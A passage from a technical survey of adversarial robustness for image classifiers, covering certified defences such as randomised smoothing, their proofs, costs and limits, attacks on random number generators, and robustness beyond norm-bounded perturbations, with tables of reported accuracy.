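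The noise can also create errors that a persistent attacker can exploit. The generative classifier in the table of thirteen defences gave a wrong label for an unaltered MNIST digit on 5–10% of random draws. Tramèr and colleagues fixed the random numbers, which did not change the classifier's accuracy, and their attack then succeeded every time. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* proposes the tool Subspace Gridsweep for testing defences after removing their randomness in this way.

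### Searching for the smallest change

AutoAttack tests a model at one value of ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) instead combines attacks that look for the smallest change that fools the model on each image. The measured robust accuracy at ε is the share of images that need a change larger than ε, so one run gives the robust accuracy for every ε. One of the attacks adapts APGD by shrinking the norm ball after each success and enlarging it after each failure.

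They chose the mix of attacks on 17 models, repeatedly giving more computation to whichever attack was expected to gain the most for the computation it used, and then tested the mix on 13 other models. They scored each evaluation by how close its whole accuracy curve came to the best result from their full pool of attacks. With 12,000 forward and backward passes per image, their ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models under l_1, on 12 under l_2 and on 10 under l_inf. There was little left to gain under l_inf, because AutoAttack was already within two percentage points of the best result on every model. The largest gain was under l_2, where the score on one ImageNet model rose from 93.67% to 98.42%.

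The ranking of the defences also depends on the perturbation limit ε, even under the same norm. When Scionis and colleagues varied ε under l_2, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places.

All of the attacks in these ensembles use gradients. Combining them can improve the robustness estimate for a model with useful gradients, but a defence such as k-winners-take-all could make all of them fail at once. A search that doesn't depend on gradients, such as Square Attack, is still needed as a check.

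## Noise that yields a proof of robustness (2019 onwards)

In the defences of 2017 and 2018, noise made adversarial examples harder to find, but better attacks still found them. Randomised smoothing uses noise to build a new classifier, which labels an image by majority vote over many noisy copies of it. The label provably stays the same for every image within a certain distance of the original. Exact search also gives proofs, but only for small networks. Smoothing works with a network of any size or design because it needs only the network's outputs.

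### From privacy to robustness

The idea came from differential privacy, a way of releasing results from a database without revealing much about any one record. It adds enough noise to a calculation that changing one record barely alters the probability of any result. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. Their defence, PixelDP, adds noise to the image or to an early layer of the network and averages the class scores over many draws of the noise.

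With the right amount of noise, an allowed change to the image can raise or lower an average score by at most a factor of e^a, give or take a small constant b. No allowed change can therefore alter the label if the top score is more than e^(2a) times the second-highest, plus (1 + e^a)b. With a = 0.5, b = 0.01 and a second-highest score of 0.2, the top score must exceed 0.57. PixelDP was the first defence with a proof that worked on networks as large as those used for ImageNet, but the proof always understated how robust the smoothed classifier was.

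### The vote and its radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact guarantee for Gaussian noise. Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier, and add independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f gives most often. If f returns the top class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, then g gives the same label to every image within l_2 distance

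R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because a normal variable has a 90% chance of falling below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean.

If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, then R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64. The noise is much larger than R. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, its length is typically 0.5 × √3,072, or about 28.

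Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most common label, A.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how often A comes up.
3. Calculate a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, return A with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

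The last step simplifies the formula, since p_B can be at most 1 − p_A. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies receive label A, the lower bound is about 0.897 and the radius shrinks only from 0.64 to 0.63. The procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius for a given image.

### Why the radius holds against every attack

Moving the image by δ also moves the centre of the noise by δ. Before the move, a share p_A of the noisy copies falls in the region of inputs that f labels A. A proof has to show that more than half of the noisy copies still fall in this region after the move, wherever the region lies.

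Cohen and colleagues therefore look for the region that would lose the most. When the centre moves, the relative change in the noise's density at any point depends only on how far along the direction of δ that point lies. The points furthest back lose the largest share of their density. The worst region consists of these points, up to a flat boundary at right angles to δ. To contain a share p_A of the copies at the start, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p_A) in front of the image. After the move, the region's share is

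Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the example, a move of 0.5 cuts the share from 90% to 61% at worst, and a move of 0.64 cuts it to 50%.

This argument holds however the attacker found δ, so it covers PGD, Square Attack and any future method. It also holds for every f, including the worst case, so p_A and p_B alone cannot guarantee a radius larger than R. A real network is usually not the worst case, and its smoothed version may be robust well beyond R.

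### Averaging does not break it

The smoothed classifier g returns the most common label over all the random draws. That label depends only on the image, the base classifier and σ, so g is a fixed function, and the theorem holds even if an attacker knows all three. EOT, which averages over a defence's random draws, is a sensible way to attack g, but it can't find adversarial examples inside the radius because there are none.

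In the one-dimensional example of Gao and colleagues, a majority vote restored the undefended classifier. Cohen and colleagues similarly prove that smoothing leaves any two-class linear classifier unchanged, and that the certified radius equals the true distance to the boundary. Smoothing can help a deep network because its boundary is irregular. If a small pocket of wrong labels lies close to an image, few noisy copies of the image land in it, so the pocket does not change the outcome of the vote.

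A deployed system must estimate the vote from a limited number of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues propose returning the leading label only if its lead passes a statistical test, and abstaining otherwise. The test keeps the chance of returning a label different from g's below 0.1%. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the system abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can force it to abstain by moving an image just inside the radius, where the top two classes are almost tied.

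The 0.1% limit applies to each attempt, so an attacker who keeps trying may still get a wrong label. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) gives a general method for removing the randomness while keeping the certificate.

Without a vote, noise still gives a guarantee, but a weaker one. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, studied classifiers that use a single noisy copy of the input. They proved that an l_2 change of length r can raise the expected error by at most 2Φ(r/2σ) − 1, which is 38 percentage points when r equals σ. On CIFAR-10 they report a guaranteed accuracy of 45% at a distance of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of over 82%. In their analysis, pixel values range from −1 to 1, so that distance may correspond to only 0.25 on the usual scale of 0 to 1.

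A certificate does not show that a label is correct. If an attacker moves an image far beyond its certified radius, g may give the new image a wrong label and certify that label too. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure.

### Adversarial training for the vote

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is large only if the classifier recognises noisy images. Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with Gaussian noise. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used adversarial training instead, with attacks on the smoothed classifier.

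Salman and colleagues first had to change the attack's objective. Standard EOT maximises the average loss over the noisy copies, and a few copies with an enormous loss can dominate that average. Suppose there are two classes and four noisy copies, and one attack leaves the correct class with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.000001. The average loss is 3.5, but three of the four copies are still classified correctly. Another attack leaves the correct class with a probability of 0.4 on every copy. The average loss is only 0.9, but all four copies are misclassified. Salman and colleagues average the probabilities before taking the logarithm, which gives losses of 0.4 for the first attack and 0.9 for the second. Cohen and colleagues had used the average loss and found their attacks ineffective.

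During training, Salman and colleagues estimated the gradient from one to eight noisy copies of each image and used it to create an adversarial example. They then trained the base classifier on noisy copies of that example. Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably worse certificates, because it does not prepare the network for noise. They also tried an attack that needs only the base classifier's outputs, but it was weak, probably because its gradient estimates varied too much.

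Adversarially training a smoothed classifier combines the two families of defence, but only the smoothing provides the proof. If the training attack is weak, the certified radii will be small but still valid.

### Removing the noise before classifying

In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) trained no new models. They added noise to the image, removed most of it with a diffusion model, and passed the result to an ordinary classifier. A diffusion model is an image generator that has learned to predict the clean version of a noisy picture. The denoiser and classifier together form the base classifier f, so the theorem applies unchanged.

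Diffusion models usually remove noise over hundreds of small steps. Carlini and colleagues used a single step, which was faster and more accurate. They suggest that repeated steps lose information about the original image, because each one adds a little new noise.

The denoiser still makes errors that the classifier may never have seen. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) searched for these errors with a step like PGD's, changing the noise in the direction that most raised the classifier's loss after denoising. They then trained the classifier on the result. A single gradient step was enough in most of their experiments.

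The table shows certified accuracy, which is the percentage of test images that the model labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one shown. Most rows use the best noise level for each radius, so one model may not reach every figure in its row. The row for Carlini and colleagues uses a fine-tuned classifier for CIFAR-10 but not for ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | CIFAR-10, 0.5 | CIFAR-10, 1.0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | ImageNet, 2.0 | ImageNet, 3.0 |
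|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecuyer and colleagues | 22 | 2 | – | 16 | – | – |
| Cohen and colleagues | 61 | 43 | 22 | 49 | 19 | 12 |
| Salman and colleagues | 73 | 58 | 38 | 56 | 28 | 20 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 79.3 | 65.5 | 35.5 | 71.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 69.6 | 62.8 | 46.6 | 74 | 40 | 29 |

Some of the gain in the fourth row comes from larger classifiers and extra training data. The results are also weaker at large radii, perhaps partly because Carlini and colleagues classified 10,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet image, while Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000. A radius of 3.0 with σ = 1 can be certified only if at most 3 of 10,000 copies, or about 100 of 100,000, receive a different label.

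Hedayatnia and colleagues' figure on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.25 is lower because they used a smaller classifier. They also ran the earlier denoising method with that classifier, fine-tuned, and it certified 57.0% at 0.5 and 42.8% at 1.0, so their training added 5.8 and 3.8 points. They tested only 100 images on ImageNet, so their one-point lead over the fine-tuned earlier method at a radius of 2.0 amounts to a single image. Their leads of six points at 0.5 and seven at 3.0 are somewhat better evidence.

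### What a certificate costs

Even if every noisy copy receives the same label, a limited sample cannot prove that p_A is exactly 1. With n copies and 99.9% confidence, the largest radius that can be certified is σΦ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n)). That is 1.5σ for 100 copies, 3.2σ for 10,000, 3.8σ for 100,000 and 4.3σ for a million. The last tenfold increase in computation adds only about 0.5σ.

Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for each ImageNet image. With the diffusion model, Carlini and colleagues could process 825 noisy CIFAR-10 copies per second, so 100,000 copies of one image take about two minutes. At that rate, one graphics processor needs two weeks to certify the 10,000 test images at one noise level. Prediction without a certificate is much faster. Using 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per ImageNet image.

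More noise allows a larger certified radius but hides more of the image. The ImageNet classifier that Carlini and colleagues used was 88.6% accurate without smoothing. Smoothing reduced its clean accuracy to 82.8% with σ = 0.25, 77.1% with σ = 0.5 and 60.0% with σ = 1.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reduces this conflict by choosing the noise level separately for each image. An attacker could then change the noise level by changing the image, and the proof above would fail because it compares two noise distributions of the same width. The paper proves that the certificate remains valid if the noise level is constant throughout the certified region. It reports good results at both small and large radii, with modest extra computation.

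*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) makes certification nearly ten times faster by calculating the effect of the noise instead of sampling it. For changes measured by the l_1 norm, it reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 84.3% at a radius of 0.5 and 76.1% at 3.0. The best earlier method in its comparison reached 69.8% and 29.2%. The calculation uses a linear approximation of the network around the image and a simpler distribution in place of the true distribution of its outputs. The results are proofs about the real network only if the errors of both approximations have been bounded.

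### Proofs without noise

Other networks can be certified without sampling. Their designers limit how fast the class scores can change as the input moves, a limit called a Lipschitz bound. Dividing the top class's lead by the fastest rate at which that lead can shrink gives a safe radius. This radius is certain rather than 99.9% likely, and computing it takes only one pass through the network.

*LipNeXt* (2026) scaled this approach to a billion parameters. At l_2 radii from 36/255 to 108/255 (0.14 to 0.42), it reports the best results among comparable methods on every measure except CIFAR-10 at 108/255, where an older network is still best with 49.0%. Salman and colleagues had certified 58% at the larger radius of 0.5 in 2019, also without extra data, so smoothing still has higher certified accuracy if a small chance of error is acceptable.

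Extra training images also help these networks. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) reports that images from diffusion models raise certified accuracy by up to eight points, and that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5%. It concludes that these gains probably cannot continue indefinitely.

### The limit in high dimensions

All the smoothing results in the table are for l_2, not for the usual l_inf limit of 8/255. A change of up to ε in each of d pixel values has an l_2 length of at most ε√d, so dividing an l_2 radius by √d gives a safe l_inf radius. In the earlier example, the l_2 radius of 0.64 gives an l_inf radius of 0.64/√3,072, or about 2.9/255. Guaranteeing 8/255 this way would require an l_2 radius of 1.74, which at σ = 0.5 means that 99.97% of noisy copies must receive the same label.

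Salman and colleagues certified 24% of CIFAR-10 images at an l_2 radius of 1.75, just above the required 1.74. That is less than the 32.24% proven for the five-layer network on the RobustBench leaderboard. The conversion from l_2 to l_∞ is even less favourable on ImageNet, where the input dimension d is 150,528 and an l_2 radius of 3.0 guarantees an l_∞ radius of only 2/255.

In early 2020, three groups showed that changing the kind of noise cannot help much for l_inf, although Cohen and colleagues had hoped that a different noise would suit other norms. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) bases its proof on a classifier that uses only the sum of all pixel values. As in the earlier linear example, aligned changes add up faster than random ones. Raising every value by ε moves the sum by εd, while independent noise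 typically moves it by only σ√d. To hide the attack, σ must therefore be at least comparable to ε√d.

Kumar and colleagues proved that with independent, identically distributed noise on each pixel, the largest l_inf radius that smoothing can certify shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, or to 1/d if the noise is uniform. In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) dropped the assumption of independence and showed that any noise that guarantees a given l_inf radius for every base classifier must have a variance that grows in proportion to d in at least 99% of the pixel values. Certifying an l_2 radius and dividing it by √d is therefore close to the best that smoothing can do for l_inf.

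Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, extended the limit to noise that varies with the image in any way. The limit applies to all l_p norms with p above 2, and to every method that uses only the probabilities of the labels under noise. Avoiding it would require more information about the network. For l_1, Yang and colleagues used uniform noise to certify 55% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5, compared with 48% for the best earlier method.

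Higher resolution does not necessarily make the l_inf guarantee worse, however. Cohen and colleagues pointed out that larger images tolerate more noise. Making a picture four times as wide and high turns each original pixel into sixteen. Averaging those sixteen divides the noise by four, so σ can be four times as large. But √d is also four times as large, which cancels the gain, so the l_inf radius would stay about the same if the extra pixels only repeated what their neighbours show.

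### Attacking the random numbers

The proof assumes that the noise is Gaussian, but software usually produces it with a pseudo-random number generator, a fixed calculation whose output only looks random. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) considered an attacker who can tamper with that generator and never touches the image or the network.

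Their first attack replaced the Gaussian noise with noise of another shape. It distorted the certificates badly but was fairly easy to detect. The second attack changed one bit in every 64 inside the default random number generator of NumPy, a widely used Python library. The usual method of turning a 64-bit number into Gaussian noise uses eight bits to choose a slice of the bell curve, one for the sign, and the rest for the position within the slice, so a bias in a single bit can change the shape of the noise. The attack made certificates overstate or understate robustness by a factor of up to 81, and the altered generator still passed the randomness tests recommended by NIST, the US standards agency.

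Such an attacker needs access to the defender's software, which is much more than most threat models allow. But there are precedents in cryptography. Dahiya and colleagues cite a backdoored random number generator that the US National Security Agency had promoted as a standard.

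## Changes to the input that a norm limit does not cover (2019 onwards)

If a 32 by 32 image of black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, shifts sideways by one pixel, every black pixel turns white and every white pixel turns black. A viewer would hardly notice, but each of the 3,072 values has changed by 1, the maximum possible. The l_inf distance is 1, which is 32 times the usual limit of 8/255, and the l_2 distance is 55, which is 111 times the usual 0.5. A plain grey image would be only half as far from the original under either norm.

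In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out that shifting an image by one pixel is a large change in any l_p norm for most images. Adversarial training and certificates for a norm ball do not guarantee robustness to such changes, but several groups have tested whether they still help in practice.

### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, allowed an attacker to rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by about 10% of its width and height, which is 3 pixels on CIFAR-10. Such a change is described by three numbers, the angle and the two shifts, so they could try a grid of 775 combinations on every image and compare the result with weaker searches. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10.

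| Training | Unaltered | One random change | Worst of 10 random changes | Gradient attack | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 62.7% | 2.8% |
| PGD, l_inf | 80.2% | 58.3% | 19.4% | 33.2% | 6.0% |
| Random rotations and shifts | 90.0% | 90.9% | 79.9% | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Worst of 10 random changes | 91.3% | 92.4% | – | – | 69.2% |

PGD training against l_inf changes gave almost no protection against rotations and translations. On MNIST it lowered accuracy under grid search to 1.2%, compared with 26.0% for an ordinary network. The accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network still fell to 6.6% when a black border kept the whole picture in view, so the loss of image corners does not explain these results.

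The gradient attack took 200 steps and did no better against the ordinary network than a single random change. Ten random guesses did better than the gradient attack. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many low peaks where a gradient search gets stuck. These peaks differ in height, unlike the peaks found by PGD under l_inf, so Mądry and colleagues' conjecture about first-order attacks does not carry over to rotations.

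The most effective training method drew ten random changes for each image and trained on the one with the highest loss, which took about six times as long as ordinary training. Engstrom and colleagues also took a vote among the network's predictions for several small random rotations and shifts of each input. Training over a slightly wider range of changes and then voting raised accuracy under grid search to 81.5% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. Adding l_inf changes to rotations and shifts lowered accuracy by roughly the sum of the drops each caused alone.

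### From one norm to another

Training against one norm does not reliably make a network robust to another either. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained with l_inf PGD had 50.7% accuracy at its own limit of 0.03 and 57.3% at an l_2 limit of 0.5, but only 16.0% at an l_1 limit of 12. That l_1 limit lets an attacker move twelve values across their whole range, whereas the network was trained on changes of about eight levels per value. On MNIST, the accuracy of the l_inf-trained network fell from 90.3% at an l_inf limit of 0.3 to 13.6% at an l_2 limit of 2.0. A network trained for l_2 had 69.2% accuracy at that l_2 limit and 0.4% under l_inf.

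*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) explains why gradient attacks had overestimated the MNIST network's robustness under l_1 and l_2. An l_1 or l_2 attacker can push a single pixel past the threshold in the network's first layer, but the gradient is zero below that threshold, so PGD has no gradient to follow towards this change.

Networks trained on l_inf, l_1 and l_2 attacks together also learned such thresholds. They appeared robust to gradient attacks in all three norms, but gradient-free attacks reduced their accuracy to about 50%. Multi-step adversarial training can therefore also lead to gradient masking, which researchers had mainly associated with single-step training.

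### Why two kinds of robustness can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh also proved that, for some data, no classifier can resist both l_inf and l_1 changes. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature, x_0, usually equals the label. Each of d weak features follows a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d for some constant α.

Take α = 2 and d = 3,072, so that η is 0.036. One weak value says almost nothing about the label, but the sign of their sum is correct 97.7% of the time. A classifier can therefore rely on the strong value or on the sum. Now consider two attacks:

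1. An l_inf attacker with a limit of 2η moves every weak value by 2η against the label. The weak values now look exactly like those of the opposite class, while x_0 still indicates the true class.
2. An l_1 attacker with a limit of 2 reverses the sign of x_0. Now x_0 indicates the wrong class, while the weak values still indicate the true one.

Suppose a classifier receives an input whose strong value indicates +1 and whose weak values indicate −1. The input may be a +1 changed by the first attack or a −1 changed by the second, and the two cases have identical distributions. Any answer that is right in one case is wrong in the other. The same holds when the signs are reversed, so the error rates under the two attacks always add up to 100%. Their average is 50%, no better than guessing, and stronger attacks within the same limits can only raise this average.

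Robustness to l_inf changes conflicts with robustness to shifts in a similar way. If the values form a grid, a shift can move x_0 to any of N positions among the weak values, where N is 49 for shifts of up to 3 pixels. A classifier that depends on x_0 can no longer locate it, and one that ignores x_0 is vulnerable to the l_inf attack. Tramèr and Boneh proved that the average error is at least one half minus a term proportional to 1/√N.

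Tramèr and Boneh stress that real images are much more complicated than this. Their measurements on CIFAR-10 suggest a far milder conflict. Networks trained for a single attack reached 71.0% accuracy at an l_inf limit of 4/255 and 66.2% at an l_1 limit of about 8. A network trained on whichever attack was stronger for each image had 61.1% accuracy when the attacker could choose between the two, about five points below the 66.2% it could have reached without any conflict. The gap was also about five points for l_inf changes combined with rotations and shifts.

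An attacker can also mix the two kinds of change, for example by using half of each limit. Mixing two norm-bounded changes does not help against a linear classifier, because the damage is a weighted average of the damage from each alone. It helped only slightly against CIFAR-10 networks, reducing accuracy from 61.1% to 58.0%. Mixing l_inf changes with rotations worked better, reducing accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. Networks trained against each type of change separately can therefore remain vulnerable to an attacker who combines them.

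### Training on a union of norms

Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways to train for several norms. Both run a separate attack for each norm. The "max" version then trains on the most damaging result and the "avg" version on all of them. Multi steepest descent, the method proposed in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, builds a single attack instead:

1. Start from the current change δ.
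2. For each norm, take the step that raises the loss fastest under that norm, and project the result onto that norm's ball.
3. Compare the losses of the resulting candidates and keep the highest as the new δ.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, then train on the final image.

The attack can switch norms at every step, so it can use an l_1 step to leave a point where l_inf steps no longer help. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the limits given above. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if no attack in any of the three norms succeeds.

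| Training | Unaltered | l_inf | l_2 | l_1 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_inf only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| l_2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| Max | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| Avg | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

Compared with l_inf training, multi steepest descent was 2.7 points less accurate under l_inf attacks and 2.2 points less accurate on unaltered images, but 31 points more accurate against the union of the three norms. On MNIST it reached 58.4% accuracy against all three norms, compared with 42.1% for the max method. It was also easier to tune. Its accuracy exceeded 50% in about 40% of the settings tried, while the max method exceeded 40% in only a tenth of them. These are good results for a small loss of accuracy, but they apply only to three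 norms that the defender chose in advance.

Tests in several norms now also appear in work on other aspects of training, such as *S2O* (Jin, Yi and colleagues, 2026), which evaluates a method that penalises correlations between a network's weights. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) shows that even a single l_1 limit covers very different attacks. With a limit of 4, an attacker can move four input values across the whole range or 64 values by about 16/255 each. Existing l_1 attacks usually make a few large changes.

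Shirian and colleagues added a cap on the change to any single input value. Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinary model, a cap of at most 32/255 preserved a median of 97% of the attack's success, while the typical largest change fell by 80%. The attack had to respect the cap throughout its search, because applying the cap only to a finished attack lowered success by up to 88 percentage points. Results varied more for adversarially trained networks. The attacks commonly used to test l_1 robustness therefore explore only part of the l_1 ball.

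### Attacks that the defender did not foresee

A network trained on a list of attacks may still be vulnerable to attacks that are not on the list. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 networks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet and tested them with eight attacks. These included attacks bounded by the three norms, smooth warps, changes to the frequencies that JPEG compression stores, and artificial fog, snow and striped noise. In each case the attacker optimised the settings, such as the brightness and direction of the snowflakes.

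To compare attacks of different strength, they averaged a network's accuracy over six sizes of change and divided it by the best accuracy achieved by training against the same attack. A score of 100 means the network does as well as networks trained against that attack. The table gives the scores for l_inf training, with limits in levels out of 255. The last column averages the scores for l_1, warp, JPEG, fog, snow and striped-noise attacks.

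| l_inf training limit | Accuracy on unaltered images | Score against l_inf | Average score against six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

A little l_inf training tripled the score against attacks that the network had never seen. Beyond about 8 levels, further training raised the l_inf score but lowered the average score against the other attacks. Improving robustness under l_inf can therefore reduce robustness to other changes, and an l_inf test alone would not detect the loss. Training under l_2 did somewhat better, but its best average was 50.7, only half of what specialised training achieved.

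### Replacing the norm with a perceptual distance

A more ambitious reply is to measure changes roughly as people see them. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) used LPIPS, the Euclidean distance between a network's layer outputs for the two images, after the outputs of each layer are rescaled to a common size. Small shifts and changes of colour leave many of these outputs similar, even when they alter nearly every pixel.

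In a test of how well LPIPS distance matches human judgement, participants saw an original and an attacked image for one second each, a quarter-second apart, and said whether they were the same. Across about 14,000 answers covering seven kinds of attack, the share of "different" answers correlated at 0.94 with the LPIPS distance computed using AlexNet, an older image classifier. Even the distance computed using an untrained network matched people's answers better than l_2 distance did.

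Attacking within an LPIPS limit is harder than within a norm ball, because there is no simple formula for the best step or for the projection. Laidlaw and colleagues' strongest attack therefore maximises

loss − λ · max(0, distance − ε),

which subtracts a penalty only when the image goes beyond the limit ε. It adjusts λ until the result stays within the limit. Perceptual adversarial training uses a faster version of this attack in place of PGD. The network can measure the distance with its own layers or with those of a separate AlexNet. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an l_inf limit of 8/255 and an l_2 limit of 1.0. The union column covers the four attacks to its left, none of which perceptual training used.

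| Training | Unaltered | l_inf | l_2 | Warps | Recolouring | Union | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| l_inf only | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Worst of the four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Perceptual, own layers | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| Perceptual, AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

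Perceptual training did at least as well as training against all four attacks, and took about a quarter of the time. The gain was larger on the 100-class subset of ImageNet, where accuracy against a union of five attacks was 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for l_2 training and 0.5% for l_inf training. But the CIFAR-10 networks were about twenty points less accurate against l_inf attacks, and the AlexNet version was fifteen points less accurate on unaltered images. The perceptual attack still reduced accuracy to at most 9.8% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on the ImageNet subset.

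Laidlaw and colleagues therefore widened the range of attacks that a network partly resists, but did not make it robust to every change that people fail to notice. How well the distance matches human perception also depends on the network that computes it. An attacker could look for changes that are obvious to people but barely affect the distance, or changes that people hardly notice but that affect it a lot.

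### Patches and unrestricted examples

Even a perfect perceptual distance would exclude attacks that people can see but that do not change what the picture shows. An adversarial patch is a small, conspicuous area, like a sticker, that an attacker fills with any pattern. A patch of 5 by 5 pixels covers only 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image, but its pixels can take any value, so it lies far outside the usual l_inf ball. Laidlaw and colleagues excluded patches from their threat model because people can see them.

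Gilmer and colleagues ran a similar test on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. Their attacker could make any change to the background, defined as all pixels more than two steps from a bright part of the digit, but could not change the digit itself. People could still read the digits, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing random straight lines across the image also caused errors, after a median of six attempts and with no knowledge of the network.

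In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest in which a model must tell birds from bicycles and an attacker may submit any picture, not just an altered version of a given one. The attacker wins if a panel of people agree unanimously on the answer and the model confidently gives the other one. The model may abstain when unsure, but it must answer correctly on at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures. A defence would win the main prize by surviving 90 days of attacks with its code and weights public.

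These rules replace the norm with human judges, which makes them realistic but expensive. Because people must look at an attack before it counts, nobody can use the rules directly in a training loop or prove anything about all the allowed inputs. Brown and colleagues planned a warm-up round with three fixed attacks (SPSA, the Boundary Attack, and rotations and shifts), and expected many entries to pass it by fitting only those attacks.

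Researchers have since used the term "unrestricted" for several different things. *SCOOTER* (2025) proposes a stricter definition and a procedure for testing altered images on people. Its criterion is whether an altered image would stand out among the original dataset's images, rather than whether it looks like a good photograph. Many ImageNet pictures are badly lit or low in resolution, so requiring photographic realism would reject some of the originals.

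### Changes inside the ball that alter the true class

A norm limit can also allow changes that alter the correct label. On MNIST with ε = 0.4, an attacker can fade a white stroke to 0.6 and draw a new one at 0.4 on the black background. A few such edits can turn a 3 into a 5, and a network that still classifies the image as a 3 counts as robust even though it is wrong.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, made such images in two ways. An automated method searched for the nearest digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and moved the original towards it as far as the limit allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An attack counted as successful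 if at least 70% agreed on a new label.

At ε = 0.3, the automated method changed people's answers for 21% of the digits, and hand editing changed them for 26%. At ε = 0.4, these rose to 37% and 88%. The paper also tested a network proven to give at least 87% of test images their correct original label under any change of up to 0.4. On the automated examples, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited examples, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but the label it guaranteed was wrong for images that people now read as a different digit.

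Adversarial training had the same effect. An undefended network gave the same label as people on 33% of the successful examples at ε = 0.3, and the PGD-trained network did so on none. Networks trained against larger changes did worse, and even those trained with ε below 0.1 did worse than an undefended network. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem but did not remove it.

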